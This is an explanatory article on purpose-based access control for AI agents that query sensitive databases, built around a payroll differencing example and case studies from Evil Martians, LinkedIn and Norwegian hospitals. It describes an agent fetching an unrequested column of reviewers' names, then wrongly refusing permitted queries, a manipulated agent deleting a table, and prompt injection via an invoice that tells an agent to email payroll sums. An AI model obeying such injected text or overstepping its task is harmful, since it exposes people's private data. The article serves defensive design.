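# Purpose-aware access control for AI agents that query sensitive data

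## How permitted queries can add up to a leak

Access control determines who may read or change which data in a computer system. Most organisations set these permissions in advance, according to people's jobs. Purpose-aware access control also considers why someone wants the data, so a nurse may open a patient's record to treat the patient but not out of curiosity. Both approaches date from a time when people, or programs with a fixed set of functions, queried databases. Many queries now come from AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task in several steps by calling tools. An agent with database access has a tool that runs the queries the model writes.

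An AI agent can make many queries, each allowed by the access rules, and the answers can together disclose information the rules are meant to protect. This problem predates language models. In *Data Security*, a 1979 survey of safeguards, Denning and Denning warned that statistical data banks "are much less secure than most people believe".

### From a request to a series of queries

A session begins with a request in ordinary language, such as which hospital departments spent more on overtime this year than last. The model translates the request into SQL, the standard language for database queries, in a step called text-to-SQL. A tool runs the query and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either answers the request or writes another query based on the result. For example, it may loosen a filter if the result is empty, or break a department down by grade if that department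 stands out.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system of this kind that OpenAI's employees use. The sample request is to find which pairs of New York taxi pickup and drop-off areas have the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times, and when that variation occurs. The agent explores the data, runs queries and checks the intermediate results. If a faulty join or filter returns zero rows, it looks for the mistake and tries again. In January 2026, the platform behind the agent held more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. By May, it held 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets, with about 4,000 internal users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*.

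People see less of this work when the agent is more independent. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, that a simple text-to-SQL interface issues one query, which the user could read. A more autonomous agent picks its own sources, retrieves more than it reports, and combines results across steps that no person inspects.

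Role-based access control often determines which data an agent can query. An administrator assigns each person one or more roles, and everyone with a given role gets that role's permissions. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page from the US standards agency NIST, credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalising the model in 1992 and cites an estimate that by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more.

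A basic role check allows or denies a query based on the requester's role, the operation, and the table or column concerned. It ignores earlier queries by the same person or agent, so an agent's fortieth query passes or fails exactly as it would have as the first. In principle, a check could take earlier queries into account. Denning and Denning described restrictions that depend on which records a user has seen before, though they added that implementing such restrictions "can be very difficult".

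### One salary from two sums

Suppose a hospital's payroll table lists 100 staff, 45 women and 55 men. One of the men is the only cardiologist over 60.

| Group | Staff | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 2,700k |
| Men | 55 | 3,520k |
| All staff | 100 | 6,220k |
| All staff except the cardiologist over 60 | 99 | 6,132k |

The hospital wants its pay analysts, and any agent that works for them, to study pay without reading anybody's salary. Ordinary column permissions may not be able to express this. According to Google Cloud's documentation, for example, a role that sums a column must also have permission to read it. Some newer products separate these permissions. *Aggregation policies*, from the manual for the Snowflake cloud data warehouse, includes a sample rule that lets an administrator query a table freely but requires everyone else to combine at least five records in each result.

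Suppose the hospital adopts such a rule. An analyst who asks for the pay of cardiologists over 60 gets nothing, because the group contains one person. The analyst's agent then runs two other queries:

```sql
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM payroll;

SELECT SUM(salary) FROM payroll
WHERE NOT (specialty = 'cardiology' AND age > 60);
```

The answers are 6,220k and 6,132k, for groups of 100 and 99 people, and both pass the check. The difference, 88k, is the cardiologist's salary, which neither answer reveals on its own.

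An analyst can work out one person's value in any column that the database will sum. If one group contains everybody in another group plus one person, subtracting the smaller group's sum from the larger group's leaves that person's value. Averages also work, since an average multiplied by a count is a sum. The analyst doesn't have to know beforehand that the groups differ by only one person, because counting both will show it, with results such as 100 and 99.

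Vendors call this a differencing attack. AWS gives an example in *Considerations and limitations*, part of the manual for a service that lets companies analyse their data jointly. A sales department's salaries add up to 1,000,000 with an employee named Jane and 950,000 without her, so Jane must earn 50,000. AWS states that applying a minimum group size to each query does not address the attack. Snowflake likewise warns that a malicious user with enough attempts might work out the value in a single row. On the payroll table, two attempts are enough. A more elaborate related attack, the tracker, works even when the system refuses queries on groups that include nearly the whole table as well as on small groups.

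### Reading, misusing and deducing

People use the word "leak" for at least three different problems, and a control that solves one of them may leave the others untouched.

The simplest kind of leak is a direct read of forbidden data. For example, an analyst whose role permits only sums might read the salary column itself, through a mistaken grant or a route that bypasses the check. The remedy is better access control, which here means correcting the grant or closing the route.

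People can misuse data that they have permission to access. A payroll clerk has to read individual salaries to pay them. If the clerk looks up the cardiologist's salary before negotiating with him over the price of a house, every permission check passes, but the clerk has still misused the data. The relevant legal principle is purpose limitation, set out in *Article 5 Principles relating to processing of personal data* of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. An organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not further process it in a way incompatible with those purposes.

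In the payroll subtraction, the analyst deduces protected data from permitted answers without ever reading the cardiologist's row. The purpose may be entirely legitimate, since a report on the pay gap between men and women is a good reason to ask for sums. In 1979, Denning and Denning distinguished access controls, which govern who may read a file, from flow controls, which govern whether a value may pass from one file into another, and from what they called inference controls, which limit what a questioner can work out from the answers. In their example, someone queries a medical file for the number of brown-eyed, five-foot blondes with hidden moles. A questioner who already knows the only person of that description learns from the count whether that person has them. Their fourth category is encryption. None of the four concerns the reason for a request, which database researchers took up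 later.

Researchers have used more terms for deduction since agents arrived. Lahjouji and Colaco use "compositional leakage" for a disclosure that emerges only when two or more responses, each within policy, are combined. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, uses "aggregation inference" for a similar question, whether a result that an agent has assembled from permitted sources is itself permitted for the person who receives it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and listed two principal unresolved gaps, limits on aggregation and enforcement when an agent calls a tool.

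### Why agents sharpen the problem

When language models only answered questions, their operators could protect privacy at a single point by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why an agent that works with data has no such point.

An AI agent draws on databases, document collections, files, outside services and its own memory at once, and each exposes data in its own way. A control on the payroll table does not cover the staff directory, which anyone can use to learn that the hospital has only one cardiologist over 60.

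An agent also works in many steps, so sensitive values pass through queries, retrieved rows, tool arguments and scratch notes before it answers. Even if an agent runs both payroll sums and reports neither, anyone who can read its logs can subtract one from the other.

A third reason is that an agent's memory can outlast the session. One user's work on Monday may leave the figure 6,220k in memory, and another user's request on Thursday may produce 6,132k, so no single conversation contains both queries needed for the leak. The OpenAI agent has personal and global memory, although Xu and colleagues describe it as storing corrections and filters, not results.

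An agent's delegated authority is often broader than any one task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more data than its current request calls for. Restricting what the agent reveals also has a drawback, because the more it redacts or withholds, the less useful its answers are. If the hospital refused every query that totals pay, for example, it could not produce its pay-gap report.

Of these reasons, many sources, many steps and a lasting memory bear directly on deduction, because they increase the number of answers an agent can combine. Excess authority mainly lets the agent read more forbidden data. Protection required trade-offs in statistical databases too, but agents make them harder to settle, because somebody must now settle them for sequences of queries that no one wrote in advance. In the survey's comparison of controls, compositional leakage is among the least protected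 risks.

### Three ways to arrive at the same two queries

An agent may gather too much even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a manager asks how much the senior cardiologist raises the men's average pay. To answer, the agent needs the total for all 55 men, 3,520k, and the total for the other 54, 3,432k. The difference is again 88k, the cardiologist's pay. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) defines this situation for a benchmark. A case qualifies if a harmless instruction leads to a set of tool results, no single result supports a sensitive conclusion such as a health condition or a search for a new job, and some combination of two or more results does. In these cases, each result in the combination also contains information the task requires, so telling the agent to fetch only what it needs would not remove the leak.

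In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction to run both payroll sums and copy the results into an outgoing email. Surapani and colleagues classify injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which untrusted text is treated as if it had the authority of the agent's user. A role check offers little protection because the agent has the permissions it uses. Yet even a perfect cure for prompt injection would not solve the problem raised by the manager's question about averages. Tallam argues that the question of what a combination of permitted data may reveal arises from a system's ordinary operation, without an attacker.

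The remaining case is a user who deliberately uses the agent to find protected data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) models an adversary who can only ask several agents questions in ordinary language. Each agent holds a separate, individually harmless portion of the data, and the adversary combines their replies with background knowledge, such as the structure of the organisation. The attack succeeds if the adversary reconstructs the protected value with high accuracy even though no agent has revealed it.

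There is some evidence that this works outside a formal model. Tallam cites a 2026 study by Li in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people after the task was split into steps that each looked harmless. Tallam also cites semantic intent fragmentation, an attack that splits a legitimate-looking request in a similar way and had a 71% success rate across 14 enterprise scenarios. The 71% figure is weaker evidence about deduction than it seems, because it covers four mechanisms, including bulk access and silent data export, and only one of them is combining details that identify a person.

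The choice of control depends partly on which of these threats the designer has in mind. AWS tells customers to assume that whoever runs the queries is trying to extract data about individuals, and that the other parties may be colluding. Snowflake recommends its aggregation policies for partners and customers whom the data owner already trusts to some extent. An instruction not to single anyone out may restrain an honest agent, but it will not stop a determined user, who can rephrase the request or do the subtraction by hand. The database log contains the same two queries in either case.

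### A read-only assistant at Evil Martians

*Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026), published in August 2026 by the software consultancy Evil Martians, describes a leak in the company's own systems. The company's internal application, which handles staffing, time off, revenue and payments, includes an assistant called Ocean. Ocean had a tool that accepted any single SQL statement for reading data and rejected statements that change or delete it. Much of the operational data was already visible across the company, so read-only access seemed safe enough. Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could now reveal them.

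The developers were not sure, so they tested it on demonstration data. They asked Ocean for all active review assignments, together with the written comments and a score for core work. Ocean returned the comments and scores, and added a column of reviewers' names that the prompt had not requested. The test used no injected text and no trick to get past the model's safeguards. It showed what the assistant could disclose, but Platonov and Turner do not report that any employee had read a colleague's scores this way.

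This is the problem of reading forbidden data. The application had rules about who could see a review, but the SQL tool bypassed them by querying the tables directly with the application's privileges instead of the employee's. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its wide privileges to fetch data for someone who could not obtain it directly. The leak did not involve deducing a score from other figures, and nobody's purpose was in question. Fetching the unrequested column resembles the case of the honest agent that gathers too much, although the prompt itself had asked for the most sensitive fields.

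The developers moved the decision out of the prompt and into program code. Each table's policy now states which rows the current employee may see and which columns Ocean may show, and Ocean cannot query a table without a policy. It can still run free-form SQL on tables that everyone may see in full. For any other table, it must use a narrower tool, which accepts exact-match filters, a choice of columns, simple ordering and a limit. When the developers repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments with no comments or scores. For a while, it was also too cautious. When asked for all current reviews, it replied that it had no tool to see them. The developers then explained in the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user may see.

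OpenAI's agent closes the same gap with access that Xu and colleagues call "strictly pass-through", meaning that users can query only the tables they could already query themselves. Either design would keep a pay analyst away from the salary column. Pass-through access would not prevent the subtraction, because the analyst's own permissions cover both sums. Ocean's narrower tool would prevent it only by offering no sums at all, which would also rule out the pay-gap report.

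A trace from the repaired system shows how readily an agent connects the data it is allowed to see. The question was about pending reviews and the projects the reviewer and reviewee shared. Ocean fetched a permitted assignment, took the reviewee's ID from it, looked up that person's name and grade, and then ran three SQL queries on open tables to find the shared project and the details of an early participant. Each call complied with the policy, and the combination was harmless. But the policy controls access to rows and columns one call at a time, and nothing in the design that Platonov and Turner describe examines what the results disclose together.

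## Purpose labels at LinkedIn and the model behind them

Ocean's policy sets which rows and columns each employee may see, regardless of why the employee wants them. Database researchers began to address purpose in the early 2000s, and their approach became known as purpose-based access control. It compares the purpose of a request with the purposes for which the organisation may use the data. LinkedIn now runs such a system on its data warehouses, the large stores that hold company data for analysis.

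### Queries tagged with a purpose

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) argued that a database should be responsible for the privacy of the data it holds, much as the Hippocratic Oath requires doctors to keep their patients' information private. They drew ten principles from privacy laws and guidelines. One requires the organisation to store, with all personal information, the purposes for collecting it. Another allows the database to run only queries consistent with those purposes.

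Their example is an online bookseller called Mississippi, whose privacy officer fills in two tables. One table lists, for each purpose and each column, which outsiders may receive the data and how long the bookseller may keep it. The other lists the employees and programs that may use the column for that purpose. Each customer's record also lists the purposes the customer has accepted. One customer, Alice, has accepted only "purchase", while another, Bob, has also accepted "registration" and "recommendations".

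Whoever sends a query tags it with a purpose. Before running it, the database checks that the user may query for that purpose and that the purpose covers every column in the query. Suppose Mallory, a customer service employee, asks for credit card numbers and tags the query "purchase". The database refuses, because only the program that charges cards may read the numbers for that purpose. While a query runs, the database hides the records of customers who have not accepted its purpose. For example, a query tagged "recommendations" can use the orders of Bob, who accepted that purpose, but not those of Alice, who didn't.

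Mallory then tries to steal the email addresses of all registered customers. Customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so the query passes both checks. To catch it, Agrawal and colleagues add a detector that compares the results with the usual pattern for that user and purpose. Customer service might normally look only at unfulfilled orders and fewer than 1,000 records a day. Mallory's query would break both patterns.

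The design needs a detector because an authorised user can steal data under an acceptable purpose tag. Agrawal and colleagues also expected to borrow from research on statistical databases, which had already produced limits on queries about small groups and on the overlap between successive queries. They presented the design as a rough first version and left open whether such limits would make statistical queries safe.

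### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, a journal article from 2008, gave the idea an exact form. They distinguish the intended purpose of data, a label that says which uses are allowed or forbidden, from the access purpose, the reason attached to a particular request. Both come from a single tree, in which each purpose is a special case of the one above it. Their example is a company that sells to consumers:

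```text
General-Purpose
├── Admin
│   ├── Profiling
│   └── Analysis
├── Purchase
├── Shipping
└── Marketing
    ├── Direct
    │   ├── D-Email
    │   │   ├── Special-Offers
    │   │   └── Service-Updates
    │   └── D-Phone
    └── Third-Party
        ├── T-Email
        └── T-Postal
```

D-Email and D-Phone are the company's own marketing by email and by phone.

An intended purpose consists of a set of allowed purposes, AIP, and a set of prohibited purposes, PIP. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. The purposes that remain are

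IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

where AIP↓ is the allowed purposes with all their descendants, and PIP↕ is the prohibited purposes with all their ancestors and descendants. A request complies if its access purpose belongs to IP*, and otherwise the system denies it. Where the two sets overlap, the prohibition wins.

A label that forbids email marketing also forbids its ancestors, such as "Direct", because a request for "Direct" covers direct marketing by any means, including email. Granting that request would allow the forbidden use.

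Suppose a customer's label allows Admin and Direct but prohibits D-Email. The calculation goes as follows:

- The allowed purposes and their descendants are Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct, D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates and D-Phone.
- The prohibited purpose, with its ancestors and descendants, gives D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates, Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.
- Subtracting the second set from the first leaves Admin, Profiling, Analysis and D-Phone.

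Byun and Li list only Admin, Profiling and Analysis as the result. They seem to have left out D-Phone by mistake, because it lies below Direct and is neither above nor below D-Email. By their definition, the company may phone this customer with an offer but may not email one. A request for Direct fails even though Direct is on the allowed list, so the marketing team must request D-Phone specifically. An earlier version under the same title, by Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), also puts direct marketing by post under Direct, and that purpose would also remain after the subtraction.

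A user states the access purpose by adding a clause such as `FOR Marketing` to an SQL query. If the clause is missing, the system assumes General-Purpose, the root of the tree. Every other purpose descends from the root, so any prohibition in a label blocks a query with no stated purpose.

The organisation can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. With cell labels, one customer can forbid a use of their income that another customer permits. The system enforces the labels by rewriting each query before running it. If a table or column label does not allow the query's purpose, the system rejects the query. For row and cell labels, it adds a condition that excludes any row in which the query would use a prohibited value. Each check takes two operations on strings of bits, so a larger purpose tree did not substantially slow queries in Byun and Li's tests. Checking every cell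 slowed queries on large tables, but an index built in advance removed most of the slowdown.

The rewriting also prevents one kind of deduction. Suppose a query requests the names of customers who earn more than 100,000, for third-party marketing, and the labels allow names for that purpose but prohibit income. The result would contain only names, but it would reveal that everyone listed earns more than 100,000. Byun and Li therefore check the columns a query uses as filters as well as those it returns. This check covers one query at a time, so it would not stop the payroll subtraction if both queries used only columns that the purpose allows.

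### Three ways of finding the access purpose

The compliance rule is only as good as the access purpose it receives. Byun and Li consider three sources for it.

The simplest way to determine a user's purpose is to have the user state it with each request. According to the paper on the model, this "requires complete trust on the users", and the privacy of the whole system depends on their trustworthiness.

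Alternatively, an administrator can register each application, or each procedure stored in the database, with a purpose. This works for a program with a narrow job, because people can use it only for that job. Byun and Li rule this method out for complex applications, which may need various data for several purposes. An AI agent that answers whatever its users ask is such an application.

The system could also infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. It is hard to make such inferences both accurately and quickly.

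Byun and Li choose to have users state their purpose, and they add a check on who may state each one. Job roles alone are often too coarse for this check. In their example, a company's email marketing team consists of analysts, who can read customer profiles, and writers, who can read email addresses. The company wants only the people who send service updates to use data for that purpose, and neither role matches that group.

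Their solution is a conditional role, which combines a role with a logical condition. The condition can refer to facts about the user, such as an assigned task, and about the system, such as the time. The company could authorise the purpose "Service-Updates" for members of the email marketing team assigned to send updates, between 9 am and 5 pm. The system rejects the same stated purpose from anyone else. In the 2004 version, Byun and colleagues were still developing this check.

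A conditional role establishes that a person may act for a purpose, but not that they are doing so. An authorised employee who looks up a customer out of curiosity at 11 am can state "Service-Updates" and pass the check.

### Inferring purpose from the query itself

In 2020, Xue, Wen and colleagues presented *GuardSpark++*, a system that infers a query's purpose from the operations the query performs on each column. It works inside Spark, a widely used engine for processing large datasets. They reject self-declared purposes as a basis for access control because such declarations cannot be trusted.

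Their example involves Alice, a doctor at another hospital, who may run statistics on a table of patients' expenses but may not see the patients' names. Her query selects expenses above 6,000, groups them by patient and adds up each group. GuardSpark++ follows each column through these steps and gives each operation one of five purposes:

- "retrieve" for fetching the data or passing it through a filter
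- "compute" for transforming it, as a sum does
- "assist" for using it to filter or group other data
- "carry" for passing it along unused
- "output" for returning it to the user

The most significant operation on a column's path determines its overall purpose, with "compute" ranking highest. The system also records whether the column reaches the user. Alice computes with the expenses and sees them in summed form, which her policy allows. The names assist with the grouping, which the policy also allows, but they appear in the output, which it doesn't. GuardSpark++ rewrites the query plan so that she receives correct sums without the names.

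On standard benchmark queries, the system increased running time by 3.97% on average. The overhead fell from 8.44% on 2 gigabytes of data to 0.89% on 128 gigabytes, because analysing a query takes about the same time regardless of how much data it reads.

The method avoids trusting the user by redefining "purpose". Byun and Li define a purpose as a business reason, such as shipping, while Xue and colleagues define it as a form of use, such as adding values up or displaying them. GuardSpark++ therefore assigns the same purpose to a researcher and a blackmailer who run the same sum, but it can let an analyst total the salaries without reading them.

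### How LinkedIn's Data Guard works

Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Guard*, describe a system that applies purpose-based access control to the data of more than a billion LinkedIn members. Members can decide separately whether LinkedIn may use their education or employer for advertising and for job recommendations. The same query must therefore return different data depending on its purpose, as in this example from the paper:

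| Member | Stored data | Result for ads | Result for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | B.A., Acme Corp | Acme Corp | B.A. |
| 234 | M.Sc., bluesky.ai | M.Sc. | bluesky.ai |

First, the teams that produce the data attach policy labels, such as "employer" or "education", that describe what the data is. A label can apply to a table, a column, a cell, or one item inside a cell that holds a list or nested structure. A central catalogue stores the labels.

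Engineers and product managers then write policies, each for one purpose and one label. A policy might allow data labelled "employer" to be used for the purpose "ads" only if the member has switched on the relevant setting. LinkedIn arranges its purposes in a hierarchy, and each purpose inherits the policies of those above it. If two policies conflict, the more restrictive one applies, much as a prohibition overrides a permission in Byun and Li's model.

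A compiler turns the labels and policies into views. A view is a stored query that users can treat as if it were a table. Data Guard creates one for each combination of table and purpose that needs it. Suppose the hospital uses salaries for pay research and lets staff opt out. A simple view for that purpose would look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW pay_research.payroll AS
SELECT p.staff_id, p.sex, p.specialty, p.age,
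       CASE WHEN s.allow_pay_research THEN p.salary END AS salary
FROM payroll p JOIN staff_settings s ON p.staff_id = s.staff_id;
```

The view has the same columns as the original table, but the salary is blank for anyone who has opted out.

When a program queries the payroll table, a component called ViewShift intercepts the request and supplies the view for the program's purpose. LinkedIn assigns that purpose to the program's service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. All of LinkedIn's production programs read the warehouse through service accounts. Assigning purposes this way is Byun and Li's option of registering an application. The text of the query stays the same, so existing programs need no changes. Ramu and Desai explain in their slides, *Hassle-free Dynamic Policy Enforcement in Trino*, that asking each team to switch its own programs to the views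 would have been slow and expensive.

The simple view above is slow because it looks up a setting for every row, and LinkedIn's settings table covers more than a billion members. Data Guard instead prepares a compressed list, called a bitmap, for each consent setting. If most members have said yes, the bitmap records those who have not, so it never contains more than half of all members. A bitmap of 200 million members takes about 134 megabytes, which fits in the memory of each machine that processes the query. LinkedIn rebuilds the bitmaps on a schedule that depends on its legal obligations, so a change of consent takes effect when the next version is ready.

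Byun and Li store allowed and prohibited purposes with the data, while Data Guard labels data only by what it is. LinkedIn can therefore change a policy by compiling new views, without modifying the tables. Tran and colleagues also criticise earlier purpose-based models for working only on whole rows. That criticism is partly fair to Byun and Li, whose labels can apply to a single cell but whose query rewriting drops the entire row when a cell the query needs is prohibited.

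Purpose-based control can work on a very large scale. In production, Data Guard enforces more than 110 policies for more than 50 purposes, using about 13,000 active views of about 4,000 tables. It protects over 20,000 table accesses a day. Automated monitoring checks access logs for programs that have bypassed the views or used outdated ones.

Processor time rose by an average of 13.2% per application in case studies of some critical uses, which did not cover the whole warehouse. In separate tests on 10 million synthetic rows, the overhead rose in proportion to the number of policies applied to a column and to how deeply the protected item was nested. Some views save time because they remove rows that later steps would otherwise process.

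### The payroll table under purpose rules

Suppose the hospital allows the use of salaries for budget planning and forbids it for recruitment advertising. If it uses GuardSpark++, which does not deal in business reasons, it lets its analysts compute with salaries and filter by specialty and age, but not list individual salaries. The three systems would then treat the same requests as follows:

| Request | Byun and Li's model | GuardSpark++ | Data Guard |
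|---|---|---|---|
| List all salaries for budget planning | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Run both payroll sums for budget planning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run both payroll sums for recruitment advertising | Blocked | Allowed | Blank result |

In the last row, purpose labels keep salaries from a program that targets job advertisements, even if it runs in the same organization as the payroll system. But in Byun and Li's model, a program whose purpose allows it to use a column can read the column as well as total it, and Data Guard, as Tran and colleagues describe it, either keeps a value or masks it. To allow only totals, the hospital would have to add another control, such as the minimum group size from its original rule.

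Even a budget planning purpose that covers only totals permits every query in the leak. The total for all 100 staff is a budget figure, and so is the total for the 99 other than the senior cardiologist, which a planner needs to work out how much the pay bill will fall when the cardiologist retires. The stated purpose is true and the planner is authorised to state it, so a better method of finding the purpose would not prevent the leak.

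Xue and colleagues recognise the same weakness in GuardSpark++. In their example, Alice adds up all patients' expenses, then those of everyone except a patient called Aaron. On the paper's four sample records, the totals are 23,300 and 15,300, so Aaron's expenses are 8,000. They suggest forbidding filtering by patients' names. The hospital could similarly forbid filtering by specialty and age. That would stop this pair of queries, but analysts could no longer compare pay between specialties, and any filter the hospital still allowed might single out somebody else. They also suggest blocking sums over very few values, but this would not help with groups of 100 and 99. Xue and colleagues call their remedies partial and say that inference attacks are not the focus of their work.

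Byun and Li write that they "are not concerned with information flow issues". Their labels govern access to the stored salaries, but the 6,220k figure that the database returns has no label, so the model does not restrict what an agent may later combine with it. They list a "sticky" policy, which would continue to govern data after collection, as future work and call it a challenging problem. Meta (2025), by contrast, enforces purpose limitation by controlling how data flows through its processing systems.

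Opting out of a purpose can make an employee's salary easier to find, because the purpose rules then create two totals that differ by that salary. Suppose the cardiologist is the only employee who opts out of pay research. His salary is blank in the pay research view, so a sum over that view leaves it out and gives 6,132k. The same sum for budget planning gives 6,220k. The difference of 88k is his salary, and neither query contains a filter. In Byun and Li's model, an analyst with authority for both purposes would only have to change the `FOR` clause to get both totals. Under Data Guard, the analyst would need results from two service accounts.

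The hospital could stop the original subtraction by registering a narrow program. For example, it might allow pay research only through a stored procedure that returns the totals for women and men, 2,700k and 3,520k. An agent restricted to that procedure could write its pay-gap report but could not isolate the cardiologist. However, the protection would come from the fixed list of questions, and an agent that can ask only two questions loses most of its usefulness as an analyst. Tran and colleagues plan to add differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers, to Data Guard, but the system they describe does not include it.

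### What an agent inherits from a service account

Data Guard's way of assigning purposes has an advantage for agents because the service account sets the purpose, which the language model can't change. An agent that runs under the hospital's recruitment advertising account receives blank salaries whatever its instructions are. If an agent had to state its purpose in each query, as in Byun and Li's model, the language model that writes the SQL would also write the `FOR` clause. A prompt injection could then change the purpose to any other that the agent's role permits.

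The disadvantage is that the agent can access everything the purpose allows, whoever is asking and whatever they ask. Suppose the hospital gives its pay agent an account with the purpose "budget planning". One manager asks about next year's budget, and another is just curious about what the cardiologist earns. The agent sends both queries from the same account, so the database treats both as budget planning. LinkedIn's arrangement suits a scheduled program that does the same job every day. When an agent has many users, the account's purpose describes why the organisation installed the agent, which may differ from why a user makes a particular request. Some newer designs therefore derive the purpose from the user's task.

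Service accounts can also hide which program is responsible for a query. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 254 public programs that connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for calling outside tools. Such a program typically logs in once with a stored credential and sends every later query under that identity. The database usually receives no information about who asked the question or what the program is supposed to do. If a reporting program and a maintenance program share a credential, the database gives them the same permissions, and a purpose attached to that account would cover both.

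The setup instructions or configuration for 207 of these 254 programs (81.5%) also called for higher privileges than the operations visible in the code required. Forty-seven explicitly called for full administrative rights, although 31 of those contained only operations that read or insert data. These figures are based on published code and instructions, so a careful administrator may have granted less in practice.

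Ma and colleagues propose giving each program its own limit, such as read-only, and blocking any query that exceeds it before it reaches the database. In their demonstration, manipulated context led a reporting program, whose credential allowed deletions, to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. With a read-only limit, their system blocked the deletion. The limit adds 28 microseconds to an average query and leaves finer decisions, such as which tables a program may read, to the database's own rules. It would not stop the payroll subtraction, because the queries for both sums only read data.

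## Stated reasons for opening hospital records

Byun and Li's role check controls who may state a purpose, but it cannot catch an authorised employee who states a false one. Many hospitals face the same problem because they let staff open a patient's record outside their normal permissions if they give a reason. The access logs show how staff use this exception and how hard it is to check their reasons afterwards.

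### Breaking the glass

A hospital system that refuses requests when it is unclear whether to allow them, as most safety-critical systems do, could kill a patient. If an unconscious man arrives from another district, the doctor on duty needs to know his allergies and medicines, even if nobody has assigned him to her. In a crisis, having the information matters more than keeping it private. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them.

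Security engineers call the usual solution "break the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) shows a typical screen. Under the message "You are about to override patient security!", the user must enter a user name, a password and a reason. The access is temporary, and the system logs who used it so that someone can review the access later.

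People also break the glass for less urgent reasons. In one of Preuveneers and Joosen's Belgian examples, a general practitioner works at an out-of-hours centre one day every eight weeks and loses access to the reports written there when the shift ends. If the patient's own doctor later wants to discuss the visit, the practitioner has to break the glass to read the report they wrote.

Preuveneers and Joosen credit Povey with an early argument for such overrides. An organisation cannot foresee every request, so its access rules will never express everything it needs. Povey proposed letting users through if they acknowledged that they lacked permission, and making their actions reversible. This works for a mistaken change to a record, but reading a record cannot be undone, so a hospital has to rely on deterrence and later review.

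### An exception that became routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. They found that staff used these exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or standard choices from a list.

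*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access control in patient records, cites figures from Røstad's thesis for eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff there could override the access rules by two routes, one for emergencies and one for legitimate needs that the rules had not anticipated. In one month, they used the second route 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record openings, and the emergency route 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to monitor hospital staff, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves in this way. Together, these users had opened about half of 100,000 patient records.

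Hystad then studied a hospital trust in southern Norway that had adopted a more refined system. Norway's standard for patient records ties access to decisions about care. If a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year, that decision gives access to the doctor who carries out the check-up. The trust's system also opens a record automatically if, for example, the patient is staying on the employee's ward or has an appointment there. This resembles purpose-based access control, except that the purpose comes from the hospital's own records.

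The exceptions did not go away. In August and September 2013, staff at the trust overrode the rules 33,577 times, giving these reasons:

| Reason | Openings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document requests from public or legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
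| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Much of this overriding is office work. The trust's 588 secretaries made about a third of all overrides in the two months, averaging 19.9 each. Its 452 senior doctors averaged 7.6.

The table records the reasons staff selected, which may not be why they opened the record. A panel of users that Hystad surveyed in several rounds ranked the risk of choosing the wrong reason third among their problems with the system. Sometimes the right reason was not on the list. Hystad also suggests that some staff may habitually pick the first acceptable reason. An earlier project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that a third of the most frequent users of exceptions did not choose a reason deliberately. So many of the 10,031 openings recorded as "quality assurance" may have had nothing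 to do with it, and they can't be identified from the log alone.

Stated reasons have been more useful for improving the rules. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative ones to work out which needs the normal permissions should cover. Røstad later recommended adding six standard reasons, such as referrals and requests from relatives. The system Hystad studied already had equivalents for four of them, but its users still wanted more.

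### Why few people check the reasons

Staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010. Norwegian hospitals mostly checked samples, the records of well-known people, and cases where a patient had asked to see the log. Oslo University Hospital tried pattern-matching software on about 7.3 million openings. The software scored each opening by how far it departed from normal use, and 150 scored especially high. The hospital referred 29 of those to the employees' managers.

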